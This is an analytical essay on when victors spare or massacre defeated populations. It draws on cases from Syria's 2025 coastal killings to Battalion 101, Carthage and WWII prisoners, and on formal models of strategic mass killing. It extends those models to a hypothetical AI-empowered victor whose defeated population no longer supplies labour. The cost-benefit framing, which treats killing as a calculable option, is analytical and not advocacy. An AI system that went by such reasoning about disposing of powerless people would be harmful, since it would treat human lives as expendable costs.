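In December 2024 the forces of Ahmed al-Sharaa overthrew Bashar al-Assad, whose family had ruled Syria for half a century. Many members of Assad's Alawite minority feared revenge. The new authorities promised to protect all Syrians regardless of sect. They also needed foreign investment to rebuild, and American sanctions hindered it. Outsiders therefore had leverage and said they cared about minorities, and the government was willing to let investigators in. Under these conditions, outside pressure should have been more likely to protect the Alawites than almost any other defeated group.

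On 6 March 2025 Assad loyalists attacked army and security posts near the coast and killed 238 personnel, by the government's count. Over the next few days, government forces and allied fighters murdered Alawite civilians. The Syrian Observer's *UN Inquiry Finds Grave Violations Against Alawite Civilians in Syria’s Coastal Region* reports about 1,400 dead, most of them civilians. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, counts more than 1,700. The hope of sanctions relief did not prevent the killings, though it may have given Damascus a reason to end them sooner. The government had largely regained control of the coast by 10 March.

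The next year and a half showed whether outsiders would penalize Syria. *Sanctions and Export Controls Relief for Syria* (2026), from OFAC, the US Treasury office that runs sanctions, lists most of the American steps in the right-hand column.

| | In Syria | In Washington |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2025 | UN investigators visit the coast | President Trump announces the end of sanctions, then signs the order |
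| July 2025 | A national committee reports on the killings; government forces abuse Druze civilians in Suwayda | The State Department takes Sharaa's former group off its list of foreign terrorist organizations |
| November–December 2025 | The trial of fourteen men opens in Aleppo | Congress repeals the Caesar Act, the main sanctions law |
| August 2026 | No verdicts yet | The State Department removes Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism |
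| September–October 2026 | The court gives its verdicts | |

Washington granted nearly all the sanctions relief before a court had convicted anyone. TRT World's *US Congress to repeal Caesar Act sanctions on Syria, document shows* describes the conditions attached to the repeal. For four years the president must report regularly on whether Syria respects minority rights, among other things, and sanctions can return if Syria fails to meet the conditions over two reporting periods. Syria must also prosecute the old regime's crimes, so Congress wanted some of the losers punished as well as the rest protected.

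By February 2026, House members of both parties were complaining about violence against minorities in Syria, according to Jewish Insider's *House members say Syrian government is not meeting U.S. expectations* (2026). Brian Mast, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Sharaa had no "blank check", but the conditions were not formally binding. Six months later the United States took Syria off its list of terrorism sponsors, removing what Damascus called the last major obstacle to investment (Dalatey, *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle*, 2026). Syria badly wanted what outsiders had, but little of it turned out to depend on how Syria treated the Alawites.

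The government put some of its own soldiers on trial, which victors rarely do, and foreign pressure probably helped, but the results were modest. Hürriyet Daily News' *1st verdicts issued in Syria violence* reports that in September the court sentenced one Assad supporter to death, another to life in prison, and a former member of the government forces to 20 years for murder. In October the court sentenced two more loyalists to death and a third to 12 years. Shafaq News' *Syria sentences two to death over coastal violence* (2026) reports that one government soldier also got 20 years for murder in October, while four others got between two months and three years.

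The court has convicted two government men of murder. The national committee had identified 298 people suspected of violence against Alawites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *أحكام إعدام وسجن جديدة لمدانين بأحداث الساحل السوري العام الماضي*. The head of the Observatory complained that the authorities were reducing one of the largest massacres of the transition "to just a few cases".

Other promises have gone unfulfilled. UN investigators found that families still struggled to locate relatives in custody and that many detainees waited a long time to see a judge, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Syria failing to maintain human rights for prisoners, UN inquiry team says*. The law meant to deal with past abuses was still a draft in late September. In *Syria's Draft Transitional Justice Law* (2026), the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre found gaps in the crimes it covered and in its safeguards.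 There is still some violence on the coast. On 10 November 2026 security forces near Tartus killed the leader of an armed group linked to the old government, according to TASR's *Sýrske bezpečnostné sily zabili vodcu ozbrojenej skupiny*.

It is still unclear how far Damascus was responsible for the killings. The national committee blamed individuals and small groups with various motives, but a Reuters investigation traced chains of command toward senior officials in the capital. The UN inquiry stressed the makeup of the army. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *مطالب عملية للجنة التحقيق الأممية من الحكومة السورية* explains that the government had absorbed whole armed factions without vetting them, and that these kept their own commanders and sources of income. If the committee is right, Sharaa had good reason to prevent the massacre but didn't control the men who carried it out. Donors could put pressure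 on him, but militiamen with grudges may not care about foreign investment. If Reuters is right, someone senior judged, mostly correctly, that outsiders would forgive a good deal.

### Sri Lanka without witnesses

Sri Lanka's government took more care to keep outsiders from watching the war. In September 2008 it told the UN and most aid agencies to leave the northern territory of the Tamil Tigers, the separatist army it was about to defeat, and it kept independent journalists away. About 300,000 Tamil civilians stayed with the Tigers, who shot people trying to escape. As the front closed in, the army shelled areas it had declared safe. A panel of experts advising the UN secretary-general concluded in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in the final months, although the government had claimed a policy of zero civilian casualties.

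An internal UN review in 2012 found that UN staff had been compiling casualty figures during the offensive, but senior officials were reluctant to publish them, partly because they feared losing their remaining access. A victor that controls access can therefore discourage outsiders from publishing what they know.

India had leverage and a motive to use it, since Tamil voters mattered in the election it was holding. It pressed for a halt, and on 27 April 2009 the Sri Lankan government announced that it would stop using heavy weapons, but the panel found that the shelling continued. About a week after the government's victory in May, the UN Human Rights Council passed a resolution largely favorable to it, by 29 votes to 12. In July the International Monetary Fund approved a loan of about $2.6 billion. The European Union withdrew some trade preferences, but only in 2010.

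The missing witnesses are only part of the explanation. Many governments considered the Tigers terrorists and wanted them beaten, so better information might have changed little. Syria let investigators in after the killings and still got most of what it wanted. Access did not come in time to save the people who died in either country, but it made some difference afterwards. Syria has convicted a few of its own soldiers, while Sri Lanka has held no comparable trial over the shelling.

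### Why killing takes many willing hands

Even when no outsiders are watching, a victor needs people to carry out the killing. Shooting a large population requires men to find, guard, transport, shoot and bury the victims. At Mytilene, the first crew's slow rowing helped save most of the population.

Most reluctance does much less. Suppose a commander has $N$ men, a fraction $r$ of them refuse, and the job takes $m$. He can carry it out as long as

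$$(1 - r)N \ge m.$$

A few refusals won't stop the victor if he has men to spare. He can also recruit replacements, which raises $N$, or find a method that needs fewer men, which lowers $m$.

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes how this worked in one German unit. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had just under 500 men, many of them middle-aged working men from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, send the men of working age to a camp, and shoot the women, children and old people. Trapp, visibly upset, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward.

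More men dropped out once the shooting began. Some asked for other duties, and others hid or wasted time. Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of the shooting. The rest shot about 1,500 people that day. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 Jews and to put about 45,000 more on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

The men who refused suffered little for it. Trapp protected those who stepped out, and Browning notes that no defense lawyer in the postwar trials could document any case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to severe punishment. The main drawback was looking weak in front of comrades and leaving them to do the shooting. Many who refused described themselves as too weak to kill and didn't accuse the others of doing wrong.

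Browning relied on statements that German investigators took from the men in the 1960s. The men had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance, so even his estimate may be too generous. Daniel Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), used much of the same testimony and argued that the men killed because they hated Jews, whereas Browning gives more weight to conformity and obedience. On Browning's account, many of the men disliked the work and did it anyway, but if Goldhagen is right, they were hardly a constraint on the regime at all, because they mostly wanted what it wanted.

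The reluctance did affect their superiors. At the next large massacre, in Łomazy in August, auxiliaries trained by the SS at Trawniki did most of the shooting. Many of them had come from the camps for Soviet prisoners. Much of the battalion's later work was clearing ghettos and loading trains, so the killing took place out of its sight. Himmler's staff had already made a similar change on a larger scale in 1941, when they developed gas vans partly because shooting women and children was wearing down the killing squads. The killers' discomfort did not save the victims, because the regime responded by finding other killers and other methods.

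### The "euthanasia" halt of August 1941

Public protest achieved more in Germany itself. From early 1940 the Nazi government gassed disabled and mentally ill patients at six sites in Germany and Austria, in a secret program later known as T4. Families received false death notices, some with obvious mistakes, and people living near the sites could see smoke from the crematoria. On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the murders in a sermon. He warned that a state that killed people for being unproductive could also kill badly wounded soldiers. Copies of the sermon spread across the country.

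Some Nazi officials wanted to hang Galen, but Joseph Goebbels feared losing the region's support for the rest of the war. On 24 August Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings. The pressure came from the wider public, which supplied the soldiers and workers Hitler needed, rather than from the staff who ran the program, who had hardly refused anything.

Historians dispute how much the protest achieved. T4 had killed 70,273 people by its own records, and its planners had aimed for about 70,000, so Hitler may have stopped a program that was nearly complete. The killing of disabled children never stopped. Doctors and nurses went on murdering adult patients by starvation and overdose in ordinary hospitals, where fewer people would notice. Historians put the total at 200,000 victims or more, and most of them probably died after the halt. About a hundred T4 staff went on to run the death camps in occupied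 Poland, including Treblinka.

### How often refusal stopped a policy

Refusal stopped a policy more clearly in Bulgaria, a German ally, in March 1943. When the government prepared to deport Jews who were Bulgarian citizens, Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker of parliament, gathered the signatures of about forty other members in protest. Orthodox bishops objected too, and the government gave way. About 48,000 people escaped deportation, although the authorities drove many of them out of Sofia and made the men do forced labor. Germany had just lost at Stalingrad, so fear of being on the losing side may have mattered as much as conscience.

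The protests did not stop Bulgarian officials from deporting more than 11,000 Jews that same month from the parts of Greece and Yugoslavia that Bulgaria had occupied, and the Germans killed nearly all of them.

Among the cases here, refusal or protest stopped a killing policy once, in Bulgaria, and only for its own citizens. It changed the method three times: in Battalion 101, in the move from shooting to gas vans, and in the "euthanasia" program. Four cases can't give a reliable rate, and they may understate how often refusal works, because an order that officers quietly ignore leaves few records and no massacre for historians to study.

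Still, other citizens, including people the government needed, saw the German patients and the Bulgarian Jews as their own, an advantage that a defeated enemy usually lacks. Soldiers and officials who would refuse to harm their neighbors may be willing to harm foreigners they have just fought. In Syria, some soldiers and officials were probably harsher than their leaders wanted. A victor that replaced its soldiers with machines would lose both those who might refuse to harm the defeated and those who might massacre them against orders.

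## The fear that fortunes will reverse

A victor that can ignore foreign opinion and count on its own soldiers may still lose a later war. The Melians appealed to the fear of such a reversal when they asked Athens for mercy, since a victor that spares its enemies can hope to be spared if it later loses. But the people most likely to take revenge are often the ones the victor has just beaten, so the same fear can also be a reason to kill them.

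### Cyrus and Scipio

In the first book of his *Histories*, Herodotus tells how Cyrus of Persia captured Croesus, the rich king of Lydia, in the 540s BC and put him on a pyre. As the wood began to burn, Croesus spoke of the Athenian Solon, who had seen all his wealth and been unimpressed. Herodotus writes that Cyrus relented because he reflected that he was burning alive another human being who had once been as fortunate as he was. Cyrus also feared retribution, since nothing in human affairs is stable.

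This report is unlikely to be accurate, since Herodotus wrote about a century later and the poet Bacchylides has Croesus build the pyre himself. But Herodotus evidently thought Greek readers would believe that a conqueror could reason this way, and he included both pity and fear as motives. The retribution Cyrus feared could have come from the gods or from some enemy he had not met yet, rather than from the Lydians, so beating the Lydians more thoroughly would not have made him feel any safer.

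The Roman general Scipio Aemilianus had a similar thought at Carthage in 146 BC, but he destroyed the city anyway. The Greek historian Polybius, his former tutor, was standing beside him. In a fragment from book 38 of Polybius, Scipio says he dreads that someone will one day give the same order about Rome. Appian writes in *The Punic Wars* that Scipio wept as he watched the city burn and recited Homer's lines about the coming fall of Troy. Appian lived three centuries later but, as Livius points out, had read Polybius.

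The story may flatter Scipio. Caliri (2013) cites the historian Emilio Gabba, who read it as part of an idealized portrait that helped to justify Rome's supremacy on moral grounds. Even if it is true, Scipio's foreboding helped nobody in Carthage. The Romans spared the lives of about 50,000 people who surrendered from the citadel but sold them as slaves. Scipio imagined a disaster for Rome, but the Goths did not sack the city for another 555 years, and such a distant danger gives a general very little practical reason to spare anyone.

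### When the defeated are the likely avengers

Rome was much more worried about Carthage itself. *Polybius Book 36.9 and 17* reports what Greeks said about the city's destruction. Some considered it wise and statesmanlike, because Carthage was a "perpetual menace" that had often fought Rome for supremacy and could do so again. Others replied that Rome used to fight only until its enemies agreed to obey, but had destroyed the Carthaginians even though they had agreed.

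The critics had a good case. Carthage had given up nearly all its warships after losing to Rome in 201 BC. When Rome threatened war again in 149, the Carthaginians sent 300 children of leading families as hostages. *Punic Wars 11-20*, a translation of part of Appian's account, describes how the consuls promised further terms at Utica and received the envoys there with the whole army drawn up on either side. The Carthaginians then handed over their weapons. The consuls only then told them to abandon the city and settle at least ten miles from the sea, and they refused. Some modern historians think that senators wanted land, plunder or military glory and used the old fear as an excuse. If the fear was sincere, disarming Carthage did not remove it.

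Roman politicians also knew that mercy could be dangerous. Julius Caesar pardoned Brutus, Cassius and others who had fought against him in the civil war, and in 44 BC they helped to murder him. The following year, his heirs published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill. In the decree, as Appian gives it in his history of the civil wars, they argued that Caesar would still be alive if he had not spared the men he captured.

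Machiavelli turned this kind of reasoning into general advice. In chapter 3 of *The Prince*, he says that a ruler should either treat people well or crush them, because they can avenge a slight injury but not a grave one. He is recommending colonies, which crush a few people by dispossessing them and leaving them too poor and scattered to do any harm. He advises the conqueror of a principality to kill off the old ruling family but keep the laws and taxes unchanged. He is harsher about republics in chapter 5. He says their citizens never forget their former liberty and want vengeance more, so the safest course is to destroy the republic or live there.

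### When mercy pays

Let $g$ be what the victor gains now by being harsh, $p$ the probability of a reversal, and $L$ the extra loss it would then suffer because of the precedent it had set. A self-interested victor does better to be merciful if

$$g < pL.$$

Suppose a victor gains 10 from harshness but would lose 200 from the precedent if fortunes reversed. With a 10% chance of reversal, the expected loss is 20, so mercy is the better choice. If the chance were only 4%, the expected loss would be 8 and harshness would be better.

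This assumes that the probability of a reversal stays the same whatever the victor does. Machiavelli's advice depends on the opposite assumption. Suppose that killing the defeated changes the probability from $p$ to $q$. The victor now has to count everything it would lose in a reversal, which is $M$ if it has been merciful and $M + L$ if it hasn't. Mercy pays if

$$g < q(M + L) - pM.$$

With the first set of numbers and $M = 50$, if killing cuts the probability of a reversal from 10% to 2%, the right-hand side is $0.02 \times 250 - 0.10 \times 50 = 0$. Killing is now better for the victor, although mercy was better before and neither the victor's gain from harshness nor its enemies' resentment has changed. If killing cuts the probability to 1%, the right-hand side is −2.5, so killing is better even if it leaves the victor 2 worse off in the short run. If killing makes new enemies and raises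 the probability to 15%, the right-hand side is 32.5, and mercy is better by a wide margin.

A lot therefore depends on whether killing makes a later revolt less likely. Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018) describes a study by Uzonyi and Hanania of all civil wars between 1946 and 2006. They argue that mass killing by a government during a war makes it harder for the opposition to fight again, and so lengthens the peace that follows. Killing that starts after the war, they say, creates new grievances without further weakening the opposition, so fighting resumes sooner.

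That second finding is the one that applies to a defeated enemy, and it suggests that Machiavelli's advice often backfires. But it is only a correlation, and a government may start killing after a war because it already expects a revolt.

Brutality also sometimes works. Alexander Downes, in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, studied the Boer War of 1899–1902 as a case in which indiscriminate violence helped to defeat guerrillas. The British burned Boer farms and moved the families into camps, where about 28,000 Boers died, most of them children. The Boer population was small enough for the British to confine much of it. A victor with better surveillance and more force could presumably do the same to a larger one.

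### Reciprocity between armies

Two armies at war usually hold some of each other's soldiers, so each is already partly at the other's mercy. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), James Morrow tested whether this makes them obey the laws of war. He concluded that states enforce these laws mainly by answering violations with violations, and more strongly when both have ratified the relevant treaty.

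For *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, Morrow (2009) and his assistants rated how each side treated the other in the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They used four levels, from full compliance to none, to rate conduct on issues such as prisoners, civilians and poison gas. The two sides had the same rating in 580 of 1,066 cases and were no more than one level apart in more than 90%.

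States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on the treatment of civilians. Morrow thinks this is partly because any armed soldier can kill a civilian against orders, while nobody can use gas until commanders issue it, and partly because civilians often can't retaliate. He also looked for cases in which one side behaved well while the other frequently committed major violations. In many, the side that behaved well had little means of retaliating. Only seven, all about treatment of the wounded, looked like a deliberate choice to keep behaving well, so Morrow concluded that states rarely show moral restraint when the other side commits frequent atrocities.

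However, the same data are poor evidence that conscience never restrains anyone. When both sides comply, they may fear each other or they may think the rules are right, and Morrow concedes that he can't tell which from his ratings. He also found that relative power made little difference to compliance, which is some evidence against the view that only fear of retaliation restrains the strong, though perhaps even a much stronger army worries about its captured men. Morrow left out everything that happened after the fighting ended, including how occupiers treated civilians, so we can learn very little from his results about the treatment of enemies who could no longer resist.

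People also take revenge when it is plainly against their interests. Morrow opens with Japanese officers at Fukuoka, which American bombers had burned in June 1945. On 15 August the officers listened to the emperor announce the surrender. The reversal was now certain, but they still took seventeen captured American airmen out of the city and beheaded them. An American commission later sentenced nine officers to death, including the colonel who had led them, but General MacArthur commuted the sentences.

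### Western and Soviet prisoners in German hands

About 3.6% of the 231,000 British and American prisoners held by Germany died, a small fraction of the death rate among Soviet prisoners. Reciprocity is one explanation. Britain and the United States held German prisoners throughout their wars with Germany, and Germans knew that mistreating Western prisoners would put their own men at risk. In 1941 the Soviet Union held few Germans, and German leaders expected it to collapse within months.

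In late 1942 the two sides retaliated against each other's prisoners. After the Allied raid on Dieppe in August, the Germans found an order to tie prisoners' hands. In October British commandos on the island of Sark tied up several Germans and shot some who tried to escape. Germany responded by shackling 1,376 prisoners, most of them Canadians captured at Dieppe. Britain and Canada shackled an equal number of Germans, and Germany then tripled its own total.

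Thousands of prisoners were now worse off because both governments believed in retaliation. But neither government went on to starve or shoot the men it had shackled. Churchill feared that British abuses could lead to massacres on both sides. After Swiss mediation, Britain and Canada removed the shackles in December 1942, while Germany continued shackling prisoners, increasingly half-heartedly, until November 1943. This caution did not protect commandos. On 18 October 1942 Hitler secretly ordered his forces to kill them even if they surrendered.

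Racial ideology is the obvious rival explanation, since the Nazis thought much better of the British than of Slavs. Both explanations predict that British prisoners would be treated better than Soviet ones, so comparing these two groups can't separate their effects, but looking at other groups of prisoners can help.

| Prisoners | Could their side retaliate? | How the Nazis saw them | What happened |
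|---|---|---|---|
| British and American | yes | fairly favorably | about 3.6% died |
| Jewish soldiers in the British army | yes | as the worst of enemies | most survived |
| French | no, after June 1940 | less favorably than the British | about 2–3% died |
| Soviet | hardly, in 1941 | as inferior and communist | about 57% died |
| Jewish soldiers in the Soviet army | hardly, in 1941 | as the worst of enemies | police squads shot those they found |

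In Greece in 1941, the Germans captured about 1,500 Jewish volunteers from Palestine, and most of them survived the war in ordinary camps because they wore British uniforms. This is strong evidence that something other than ideology protected them, but it was not always the threat of retaliation. Most Jewish soldiers in the French army also survived captivity, even though the armistice of 1940 had made France free its German captives, leaving it none to retaliate against. Germany wanted French labor and the cooperation of the French government, and many German officers were also used to following the Geneva rules in the west.

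Race did affect how the Germans treated French army soldiers. In May and June 1940, German units murdered perhaps 3,000 black African soldiers who had surrendered, while usually taking their white comrades prisoner.

Ideology best explains how badly the Germans treated captured Soviet soldiers. Hitler told his generals in March 1941, before either side had taken any prisoners, that a communist soldier was no comrade. In July the Soviet government offered to follow the older Hague rules if Germany did the same. Germany refused, which left its own captured soldiers without an agreement to protect them. Millions of Germans were later held in Soviet camps, but nobody in Berlin expected that in 1941, so fear of it could not have restrained anyone.

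Reciprocity better explains why treatment of Western prisoners never collapsed. In February 1945, after the bombing of Dresden, Hitler talked of renouncing the Geneva Convention. His military advisers answered that Germany would lose more than it gained.

The German surrender removed the danger of retaliation, so it is a rare chance to see how captors behaved without it. The Americans and British put millions of surrendered Germans into new categories to avoid giving them the rations and housing that prisoners of war were due. The Americans kept more than a million of them in open fields along the Rhine, where most historians think that between 3,000 and 10,000 died. The end of reciprocity probably contributed to this much worse treatment, but food was also short all over Europe, and the guards had just learned about the concentration camps. More than 99% of the men in those fields survived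 with no German government left to protect them, so although fear of retaliation had improved their treatment, most of them did not need it to stay alive.

### Insecurity as a reason for massacre

So far the fear of reversal has mostly protected soldiers whose own side could hit back, but it has often endangered civilians. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), in *Draining the Sea*, examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the guerrillas had a lot of active local support or seriously threatened the regime.

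The title comes from Mao's comparison of guerrillas to fish that swim among the people. Valentino, quoted in Political Violence at a Glance's *Political Violence Thought of the Week* (2012), explains that guerrillas are hard to find, while the villagers who feed them can neither hide nor defend themselves, so some governments find it easier to attack the villagers. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018), in *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings*, found that governments killed at least 1,000 civilians in just under half of the popular uprisings they studied, and that the risk depended strongly on the type of resistance.

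Downes's 2006 article *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* argues that in long wars of attrition between states, they attack civilians mainly because they become desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives. The other main reason is that in wars of annexation they want to keep the enemy's land. His *Targeting Civilians in War* adds that a state trying to annex territory sees the people living there as a threat, and that democracies have been especially likely to target civilians when desperate. The British blockade of Germany in the First World War and the American bombing of Japan in the Second both fit his account of desperation.

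Ethnic hatred seems to explain less than one might expect. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that ethnic or religious differences between the two sides explained how many civilians they killed. Signing the Hague or Geneva Conventions made no visible difference either. But an average over many wars can hide a few in which hatred was decisive, as it was in Germany's murder of the Jews.

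The data behind all this research are rough. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War* notes that nobody knows how many civilians died in the First World War, even to the nearest million. The record of colonial wars is thinner still. *Civilized Barbarism* criticizes most studies for leaving these wars out, and Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay for including them without considering why colonial armies in particular might target civilians. This gap is unfortunate because colonial armies often had far less to fear from their enemies than other armies did.

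Most of these civilians also died during the war, so their deaths may be weak evidence of how a victor behaves afterwards. The Katyn massacre is a closer case. In the spring of 1940, months after Poland had collapsed, the Soviet secret police shot nearly 22,000 unarmed Polish prisoners, including thousands of army officers. The Soviets wanted to keep eastern Poland, and the head of the secret police described the prisoners as committed enemies who were only waiting for their release to start fighting again. Little more than a year later, Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Stalin decided to raise a Polish army, and its commanders began asking where their officers were.

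A victor with nothing to fear would have had no such reason to shoot them. In the second inequality, $p$ and $q$ would both be zero, and mercy would be the better choice only if $g$ were negative, that is, if harshness did the victor more harm than good for some other reason. Such a victor would lose one reason for mercy and also one of the main reasons for massacre. For people who are already defeated, removing the reason for massacre may well matter more, because they hold no prisoners and can't retaliate, and victors have often killed them out of fear. But the victor would have to believe that it was safe, and it is not clear that the Romans felt any safer once Carthage had given up its weapons.

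## What a purely self-interested victor would do

A victor weighs the labor of the defeated, the opinion of outsiders and the danger of revolt, and a change in one can alter how much the others matter. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) gives a formal model of such decisions by rulers who feel neither pity nor hatred and care only about income. The model concerns governments and ethnic groups within one country, but a victor that rules a conquered population is in much the same position.

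### When it pays rulers to kill

Suppose a ruling group, $j$, shares a country with a weaker group, $i$. Each year there is a surplus to divide:

$$S = \beta N + R.$$

Here $N$ is the total population and $\beta$ is what each person produces. $R$ is income from natural resources such as oil or diamonds, which doesn't depend on how many people are alive. Group $i$ can either accept the share the rulers offer or revolt. War destroys an amount $d$ of the surplus, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the population. $\delta$, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much both sides care about the future. If $\delta$ is 0.9, they value a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

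The rulers do better to refrain from killing group $i$ if

$$R < (d - \beta N)(1 - \delta) + \delta\beta N_j,$$

where $N_j$ is the number of people in the ruling group.

If the rulers kill group $i$, they lose everything it would have produced from next year on. If they spare it, they have to give it as much as it could expect to get by fighting, to make revolt unattractive. The inequality holds when the lost output would be worth more than what they would have to give.

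A more destructive war (a larger $d$) makes revolt less attractive, so the rulers can keep the peace by conceding less. The rulers' own future output, $\delta\beta N_j$, has the same effect, because rebels who won and wiped out the rulers would do without it. Output in the year of the war, $\beta N$, has the opposite effect, because rebels could seize it, whereas a massacre doesn't reduce the rulers' output until the following year. The factor $1 - \delta$ makes these one-year effects small when both sides are patient.

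Take a country of 100 people, with 60 in the ruling group and 40 in the other. Let $\delta$ be 0.9, and let a war destroy 50. If each person produces 1, the right-hand side is $(50 - 100) \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 60 = 49$, so the rulers spare the others as long as resources bring in less than 49. If each person produces only 0.1, the threshold falls to 9.4. If the country earned 20 from oil, the rulers would therefore spare the others at the higher productivity but not at the lower one, even with the same oil income and politics.

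If people produce nothing, the threshold is 5, and it is above zero only because war is destructive. If $d$ is also zero, the threshold is zero, and the victor gains from killing whenever there is any resource income.

Oil is only the most familiar example of $R$. In *Strategic Mass Killings* (2010), which presents an earlier version of the model, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner meant their resource term to cover all public revenue that needs little labor, which would include the output of automated factories.

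### Lowering the chance of revolt

Because numbers alone decide who wins in the 2015 model, forty prisoners in a locked camp are as dangerous as forty armed rebels. A victor with AI-enabled dominance would have much better odds than that. The extension that follows is not in either version of the model, but it needs only one change. Let $p$ be the chance that a revolt succeeds, whatever the size of the group. Sparing group $i$ then pays if

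$$p\,[S - d(1 - \delta) - \delta\beta N_j] \le \delta\beta N_i.$$

The left-hand side is what the rulers give up each year to keep the peace, and the right-hand side is the output they would lose by killing. Setting $p$ equal to group $i$'s share of the population, 0.4 in the example, gives the original condition. The table shows the level of resource income above which the rulers would gain by killing.

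| Output per person | Threshold for $R$ if $p = 0.4$ | Threshold for $R$ if $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | about 3,560 |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | about 360 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |

At an output of 0.1 per person, cutting the chance of a successful revolt from 40% to 1% raises the threshold from 9.4 to about 360. The defeated are no more useful than before, but the risk of keeping them is now so low that even a small amount of tax outweighs it. Weakening the defeated can therefore give a self-interested victor more reason to spare them.

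In the bottom row, by contrast, people produce nothing, so any payment to them exceeds what they produce, and the threshold stays at 5 unless $p$ is exactly zero. But the amount at stake shrinks as revolt becomes less likely to succeed. Suppose resources bring in 100 a year. If revolt has a 40% chance of success, killing the people saves the rulers 38 a year, more than a third of their income. If the chance is 1%, it saves them 0.95, and even a mild dislike of massacre could outweigh that.

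The defeated are therefore in danger when their labor is worth nothing to the victor and there is a real chance they will revolt. They can then demand a large share while contributing nothing, and the victor can avoid giving it to them only by killing them. German leaders saw Soviet prisoners in roughly this way in the autumn of 1941.

A self-interested victor would pass through this combination if it stopped needing labor before it became secure, but not if it became secure first. Which of the two constraints AI would remove first is a separate question.

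The calculation also makes killing look more attractive than it often is, because the model's rulers can only pay or kill. Real victors can also make revolt less likely by disarming people, watching them, locking up their leaders or moving them away from the border. If such measures bring $p$ close to zero for less than a massacre would cost, a victor that cares only about income will prefer them.

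### Fair treatment that outsiders insist on

In the 2010 version, the government raises revenue by taxing everyone's output and selling resources. The losers are entitled to a minimum fraction of that revenue, tied to their share of the population. The threat of future rebellion can enforce this minimum, but so can a commitment to democracy or pressure from foreign donors. After a war, the winner decides how many of the losers to kill.

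Killing the losers shrinks their claim on the revenue, but it also ends the taxes they pay. Suppose again that there are 60 winners and 40 losers, and that each person produces 1 and pays 0.2 in tax. Taxes then bring in 20, and resources bring in another 30. Outsiders make the winners give the losers at least 30% of a proportional share in one case and at least 50% in the other.

| | Losers spared, 30% minimum | Losers spared, 50% minimum | Losers killed |
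|---|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| Paid to the losers | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Left for the winners | 44 | 40 | 42 |

With the lower minimum, the losers pay 8 in tax and get 6 back, so the winners gain by keeping them alive. The higher minimum, which outsiders demanded to make treatment fairer, gives the losers 10 back, so the winners gain by killing them instead. Esteban and colleagues describe this as replacing discrimination with elimination.

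The result depends on outsiders who can enforce a fair division but can't stop a massacre. This is plausible because different bodies often handle the two tasks. Donors and lenders can attach conditions to their money over many years, while stopping a massacre usually takes soldiers and the agreement of the UN Security Council.

Outsiders can do more good by limiting the killing itself. In the 50% case, killing fewer than 10 of the 40 losers leaves the winners worse off than killing nobody, because they lose the taxes at once while the losers' claim shrinks only a little. Killing more than 10 leaves them better off, and they do best by killing everyone. If they know that foreign troops will arrive before the toll reaches 10, they will not start. In this model, a self-interested government kills on a large scale or not at all, so the threat of an intervention that would only limit the deaths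 can prevent them entirely.

Morelli (2016), in *Incentives and constraints for mass killings*, concludes that judging either kind of intervention requires knowing the country's economy and social divisions. A demand for fair treatment does little harm and may do some good where labor is productive and the government has few other sources of income. It could be dangerous where the government depends on oil revenue, unless someone is also ready to stop a massacre.

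Darfur, in western Sudan, illustrates the 2010 version of the model. In 2003, government-backed militias began killing and expelling the region's black African civilians. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people had to leave their homes. Sudan was earning more from oil, but the rest of its economy still produced little. Peace deals elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections, which would have given neglected groups a stronger claim on the oil money, and foreign governments were plainly reluctant to step in. These conditions fit the model, but rebels in Darfur had also attacked government forces in early 2003, and a government that wanted only to crush them might have attacked the same villages.

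### When the defeated are neither useful nor dangerous

If revolt is impossible, so $p$ is zero, and nobody outside can enforce a claim, the victor no longer has to give up anything to keep the peace. In the 2015 model, only the output of the defeated would then matter, so a victor would spare anyone who produced anything.

That leaves out two things that matter once labor is worth little. One is upkeep: let $c$ be what each person's food, land and guarding cost the victor each year. The victor may also care whether the defeated live, so let $v$ be the income it would give up each year to keep one of them alive. This extension, like the last, is not part of the published model. Counting all future years, sparing the group is better than killing it by

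$$\frac{\delta(\beta + v - c)N_i}{1 - \delta}.$$

If labor is worthless, $\beta$ is zero and the result depends on whether $v$ is greater than $c$. With 40 people and $\delta = 0.9$ again, if the victor values each life at 0.03 a year and upkeep costs 0.02, sparing them is better by 3.6. If the two numbers are swapped, killing them is better by 3.6. More patience increases the difference in either case but never changes which choice is better.

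A purely self-interested victor has a $v$ of zero, so it will want to be rid of the defeated if they are any burden to it, and will be indifferent if they are not. The argument about AI is right on this point, given its assumptions, because a victor without values of some kind has no reason to put up with even a small burden.

The size of $c$ depends partly on what the victor wants. People who farm their own land don't need the victor to feed them, but the victor may have another use for the land, and the land's value in that use is part of $c$. For a victor with more land and energy than it can use, $c$ might be close to zero. A victor with projects that could use every acre would lose something substantial by leaving anyone in place, much like the settlers in California.

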